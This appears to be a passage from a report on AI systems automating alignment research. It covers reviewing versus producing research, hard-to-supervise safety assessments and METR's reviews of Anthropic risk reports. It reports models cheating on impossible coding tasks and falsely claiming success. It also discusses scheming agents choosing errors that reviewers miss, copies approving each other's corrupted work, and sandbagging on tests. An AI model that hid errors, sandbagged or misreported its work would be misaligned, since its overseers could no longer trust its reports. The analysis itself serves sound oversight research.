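and even instant production could not raise it above 5. If AI also makes the reviewing ten times as fast, the whole team works ten times as fast. The one-fifth share is invented, but a limit of this kind applies whenever people have to do the checking. Safety research would speed up too. The remaining errors would be the ones that the system both makes and overlooks, and people who had watched it catch many others might see no reason to search for them.

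AI systems that are strong at producing research but weak at reviewing it still speed up development wherever results are easy to check. METR (2026) reported in June that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on other work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that work on making models more capable is usually easy to check, because developers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Much safety research has no such easy check. This suggests that this combination of abilities speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

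The opposite combination, a strong reviewer that cannot produce research, looks safest because it could find errors in people's safety research without making AI development much faster. However, it could also make a weak producer useful by discarding its bad papers. Suppose 2 of an agent's 100 papers are good. A reviewer that accepts 90% of good papers and 1% of bad ones would pass about three papers, of which about two would be good. If it accepted 10% of bad papers, it would pass about 12, and still only about two would be good. Developers could also train the producer using the reviewer's verdicts as a reward.

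A rise in reviewing ability may therefore be an early sign that production will soon improve, and a developer that tests only production would miss that sign. This is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a fairly perceptive reviewer and still couldn't repair their papers, and filtering attempts fails if none of them are good.

A system that is weak at both reviewing and producing research poses little risk through its research as long as people know it is weak. But no current system belongs in a single row. The same models that match skilled people at optimising code did little better than guessing on TASTE, which tests whether a model can tell which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

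### Errors without any intent to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research. Each generation helps establish that the next one is safe, and the next one then joins the work on its own successor. They assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, because people would then know they had failed. They worry that the research programme could fail while everyone believes it has succeeded.

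The programme's final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If people deploy models whenever the estimate is 99%, about 99 in 100 of those models should be free of scheming.

Producing such an estimate involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. A lack of clear criteria alone does not make a task hard to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so they can supervise an AI system that labels pictures.

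Interpreting a safety test is much harder. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to measure stand-ins, such as its answers to honesty tests or its behaviour in artificial scenarios. They then have to judge how much these reveal about what it would do with real power. They also have to combine many results into one estimate and decide which lines of research deserve more effort.

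If people's judgement on these tasks is flawed, agents trained on that judgement will learn the flaws, and people reviewing the agents' work will tend to miss them. Human researchers have the same problem. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors like these:

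- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the surviving errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might, for instance, give a file a name that tells the model under test what the test is for, and a reviewer might never think to check.
- Copies of one model share the same parameters, training data and training methods, so their errors have more in common than those of separate people.
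- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which pushes reviewers to read quickly and makes it harder to trace how the results depend on each other.
- An argument for the safety of a superhuman system may use concepts that people cannot follow.

In most fields, later experience exposes such errors. Physicists corrected their mistakes because they kept testing their claims, and being wrong about the aether did no serious harm in the meantime. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

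None of these steps requires an agent to want to mislead anyone. Even an agent that gives its best answer will repeat the mistakes its training rewarded, and the resulting work can be as wrong as work that was deliberately sabotaged.

The argument is mostly theoretical, and the evidence from current models supports only part of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models overclaim when they cannot do a task. But anyone who knows the task is impossible can spot a false report of success, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The overstated write-ups in InnovationEval are closer to what they fear, though people who read the agents' records still found the problem.

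### What training on approval can do

An invented example shows how training for approval can make research look better than it is. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 900 are sound, 80 have errors that reviewers catch, and 20 have errors that reviewers miss. The developer then trains the agents to win the reviewers' approval. The training corrects 70 of the 80 errors and disguises the other 10 so that reviewers miss them.

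| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results | 900 | 970 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 80 | 0 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 20 | 30 |
| Accepted results that are wrong | 20 of 920 (2.2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

Rejections fall to zero, so the agents look flawless. They have improved, since their total errors fell from 100 to 30, but anyone who relies on the accepted results is worse off than before.

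The reviewers' recall has also fallen from 80% of the errors to none, although their skill has not changed. They would still score 80% on a known-error test that used the old errors. Such a test stays informative only if it uses new errors from the agents that the reviewers are supposed to check.

The harm depends on how many errors the training disguises. If it had corrected all 80, only 2% of the accepted results would have been wrong, a slight improvement. Disguising two of the 80 would have cancelled that improvement. The developer cannot tell from the rejection rate which of these happened, because it falls to zero in every case. To find out, the developer would have to check a sample of accepted results by a better method, such as repeating the experiments.

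### Ten papers with one assumption

Safety assessments can also go wrong even when every paper behind them is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers is undermined.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose people initially think the model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming after $n$ papers is $1/(1 + 2^n)$, which is about 0.1% after ten.

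Now suppose there is a probability $q$ that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the papers has any bearing on the question. If the results themselves give no clue about whether the theory is right, then

$$P(\text{scheming}) = \frac{1 - q}{1 + 2^n} + \frac{q}{2}$$

A large volume of AI research can give false comfort. With $q$ at 10%, the probability of scheming after ten papers is 5.1%, about 50 times the first estimate. Another thousand papers with the same assumption could not bring it below 5%, but one good test of the theory might.

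In practice nobody knows $q$, and people may not notice that the papers share an assumption. Shared assumptions can come from the agents, from biases common among human reviewers, or from standard methods in the field. Replacing a panel of human reviewers with several AI reviewers could add to the problem, because AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms much more than people do. Asking an agent to pick out a few decisive papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

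Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for such tasks, and neither is ready. Developers could train on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better ones. But they cannot confirm that it does unless they can evaluate the harder task. They could also break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the parts would still need judgement, and existing methods of this kind do not properly combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

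One of their suggestions for improving tests of reviewing is to use tasks that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert cannot. The expert's verdict would serve as the answer key, and the test would measure how much an AI system or a new procedure helps the non-expert. The non-expert's position resembles the one people will be in when they supervise systems that know more than they do.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

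Carlsmith shares some of these worries, but he expects that people can evaluate much more of the work. He bases part of his case on the distinction between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. An AI system's record on questions with known answers might give people reason to trust its process, as might methods for inspecting what happens inside it.

Evidence about the process helps most against deception. Bowkis and colleagues' agents are already honest in the relevant sense, and they still make errors that nobody catches. The evidence would therefore have to show that an agent is competent at hard-to-supervise tasks as well as honest, and people struggle to measure competence on such tasks.

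The other part of Carlsmith's case is that a lot of alignment research is empirical and resembles biology or computer science, where people can evaluate results fairly well. Companies also have commercial reasons to build AI that does such science well, so they will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. Their solutions should carry over to safety research unless a scheming model treats it differently.

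Carlsmith is pessimistic only about conceptual research, which he defines by how people can evaluate it, not by the thinking it requires. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because experiments and mathematics could test it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without needing major conceptual advances that make no testable predictions.

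*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks measured the results, and each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

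The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. The short training runs favored the agents because they can try many ideas, so the comparison does not show that the agents would choose better than the researchers if they had only one attempt.

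Chen and colleagues chose this work partly because it avoids the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, since a benchmark can test whether a fix works. But this avoids the danger only for the fix itself, which is the part of the problem the agents have automated. People still have to do the part that is hard to supervise, which is judging what a better score on a deception benchmark implies about deception in real use.

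A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that even ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. Some experiments suggest that the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals in about 1 millisecond, and others suggest about 10. Both results replicate. According to the reader, one of the experiments was not measuring reabsorption, and the researchers had assumed it was without realising it. Carlsmith replied that once somebody proposes that explanation, an experiment can probably test it. The reader answered that an AI system can also say that nothing is missing, and nobody can test that claim in the same way. The deletions that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test suggest that AI systems do have trouble noticing what is missing.

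Carlsmith's optimism is less reassuring the more a safety assessment depends on questions that no experiment can settle before deployment. If the assessment is mostly about whether a technique works in measurable ways, agents could soon do much of the work reliably. But if the conclusion depends on whether those measurements apply to a far more capable model, more experiments of the same kind will not help much.

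### When the author wants to deceive

A scheming agent would choose errors that its reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer always catches 16 of 20 types of error and never catches the other four. It would score 80% on a known-error test with equal numbers of each type, but it would catch nothing if the agent knew which four types it misses and made only those errors.

A test of reviewing for this purpose therefore needs an opponent who tries to get errors past the reviewer and can learn from failed attempts. It should include sound work, so that a reviewer cannot succeed by flagging everything as flawed, and report the reviewer's worst result as well as its average. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to help find them. In a November 2026 study, auditors struggled to identify deliberately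 corrupted safety research.

In one respect deception is easier to defend against than honest error. An honest mistake in one paper says little about the author's other papers, but proof of deliberate corruption is a reason to distrust all of them. Suppose an agent has to corrupt five results to change a conclusion, and the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each one. If these chances are independent, the reviewer catches at least one with probability

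$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

so even a mediocre reviewer would often be enough to start an investigation. If a single blind spot hides all five, the chance is still only 30%. Investigators would also have to tell sabotage from carelessness, which is difficult when models make so many careless mistakes.

A model that knows what reviewers notice can use that knowledge to catch another agent's errors or to check whether its own would go unnoticed. A high score on a reviewing test shows that a model has this skill, but not how it would use it. If the same model writes and reviews the research, a scheming copy could approve another copy's corrupted work. A weaker reviewer that people have better reason to trust may then be more useful than a stronger one whose loyalty is in doubt. These points are inferences from the possibility that the reviewer is taking part in the deception.

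A scheming model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which makes a low score less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

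### How developers define dangerous research ability

Large AI developers have published frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For AI research, their thresholds mostly describe production or its effects. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the "High" level at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level was fully automated AI research. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that can replace any Google team working on improving AI. None of these definitions lists reviewing as a separate ability.

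The ratings in system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, are similarly broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that none of the three models reached High for self-improvement, although OpenAI treated all three as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk from automated AI research as low, on the grounds that the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers and speeds up their work in line with the existing trend.

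Both reasons concern overall research output. A model could fall well below human researchers on that measure because it chooses poor projects, yet review papers better than most human researchers. An overall rating would not show that the model belongs in the weak–strong row of the table, where production might improve quickly once developers used the model's judgement to filter or train other agents.

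METR's outside tests come closer to separating the two abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. One had the model carry out open-ended research and write a report, another was a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a third tested conceptual reasoning. The third is closest to reviewing because a reviewer has to judge arguments, but it would not show whether a model can find the flaw in an experiment.

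Watching an agent's choices can be more informative than looking at its score, as METR's (2026) tests of Mythos 5, an earlier model, show. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

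According to METR (2026), the later Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. One would expect this improvement from a model that is getting better at producing research, but it is little evidence of whether the model's ability to review research has kept up. To find out, a developer would need to measure how many subtle errors the model catches in unfamiliar research, how often it raises false alarms, and how well it reviews work by an author who is trying to fool it.

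### METR's reviews and the argument from limited ability

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments and found errors in them. These reviews are a small example of people checking a safety assessment.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field was very low. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

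METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed anyway because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not do research well enough in the fields that mattered.

Limited ability also mattered in the October review of Anthropic's next report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a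 higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Limited ability is a legitimate reason to think that a model is safe, because a model that cannot carry out a harmful plan cannot cause harm through that plan, whatever its goals are. But this argument stops holding as models improve. METR published the October review about 3.2 months after the date the report covers. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate, time horizons would have grown by about 85% in that time, though time horizons are only a rough guide to how quickly other abilities change.

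The argument also has to address the ability that creates the risk. To mislead people with false research, a model needs to produce work that passes review, and mediocre work can pass a weak review. Evidence that a model cannot automate a whole research team therefore does not show that it cannot get a decisive error past busy reviewers. METR's reasoning would be stronger with a direct measure of how often reviewers miss errors that a model is trying to hide. That conclusion is this report's inference, not METR's.

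In November, METR reviewed the other half of the argument, the risk from automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but adds that these models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR both had access to extensive internal data and still disagreed about whether the models had passed a threshold for research ability, which suggests that the threshold is hard to apply.

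Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk under assessment. But readers must now judge the conclusions without most of that evidence, like a reviewer who has the manuscript but no logs. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the judgement would not have been easy even with full access.

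In Anthropic's August report, Claude also reviews the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer could well catch a miscounted survey answer like the one METR found in the February report. Its opinion on whether the evidence as a whole shows that the risk is low deserves much less weight, because that judgement is hard to supervise and concerns whether people can trust models like Claude. To know how much weight to give that opinion, Anthropic would have to test how often Claude objects to assessments that experts know to be wrong.
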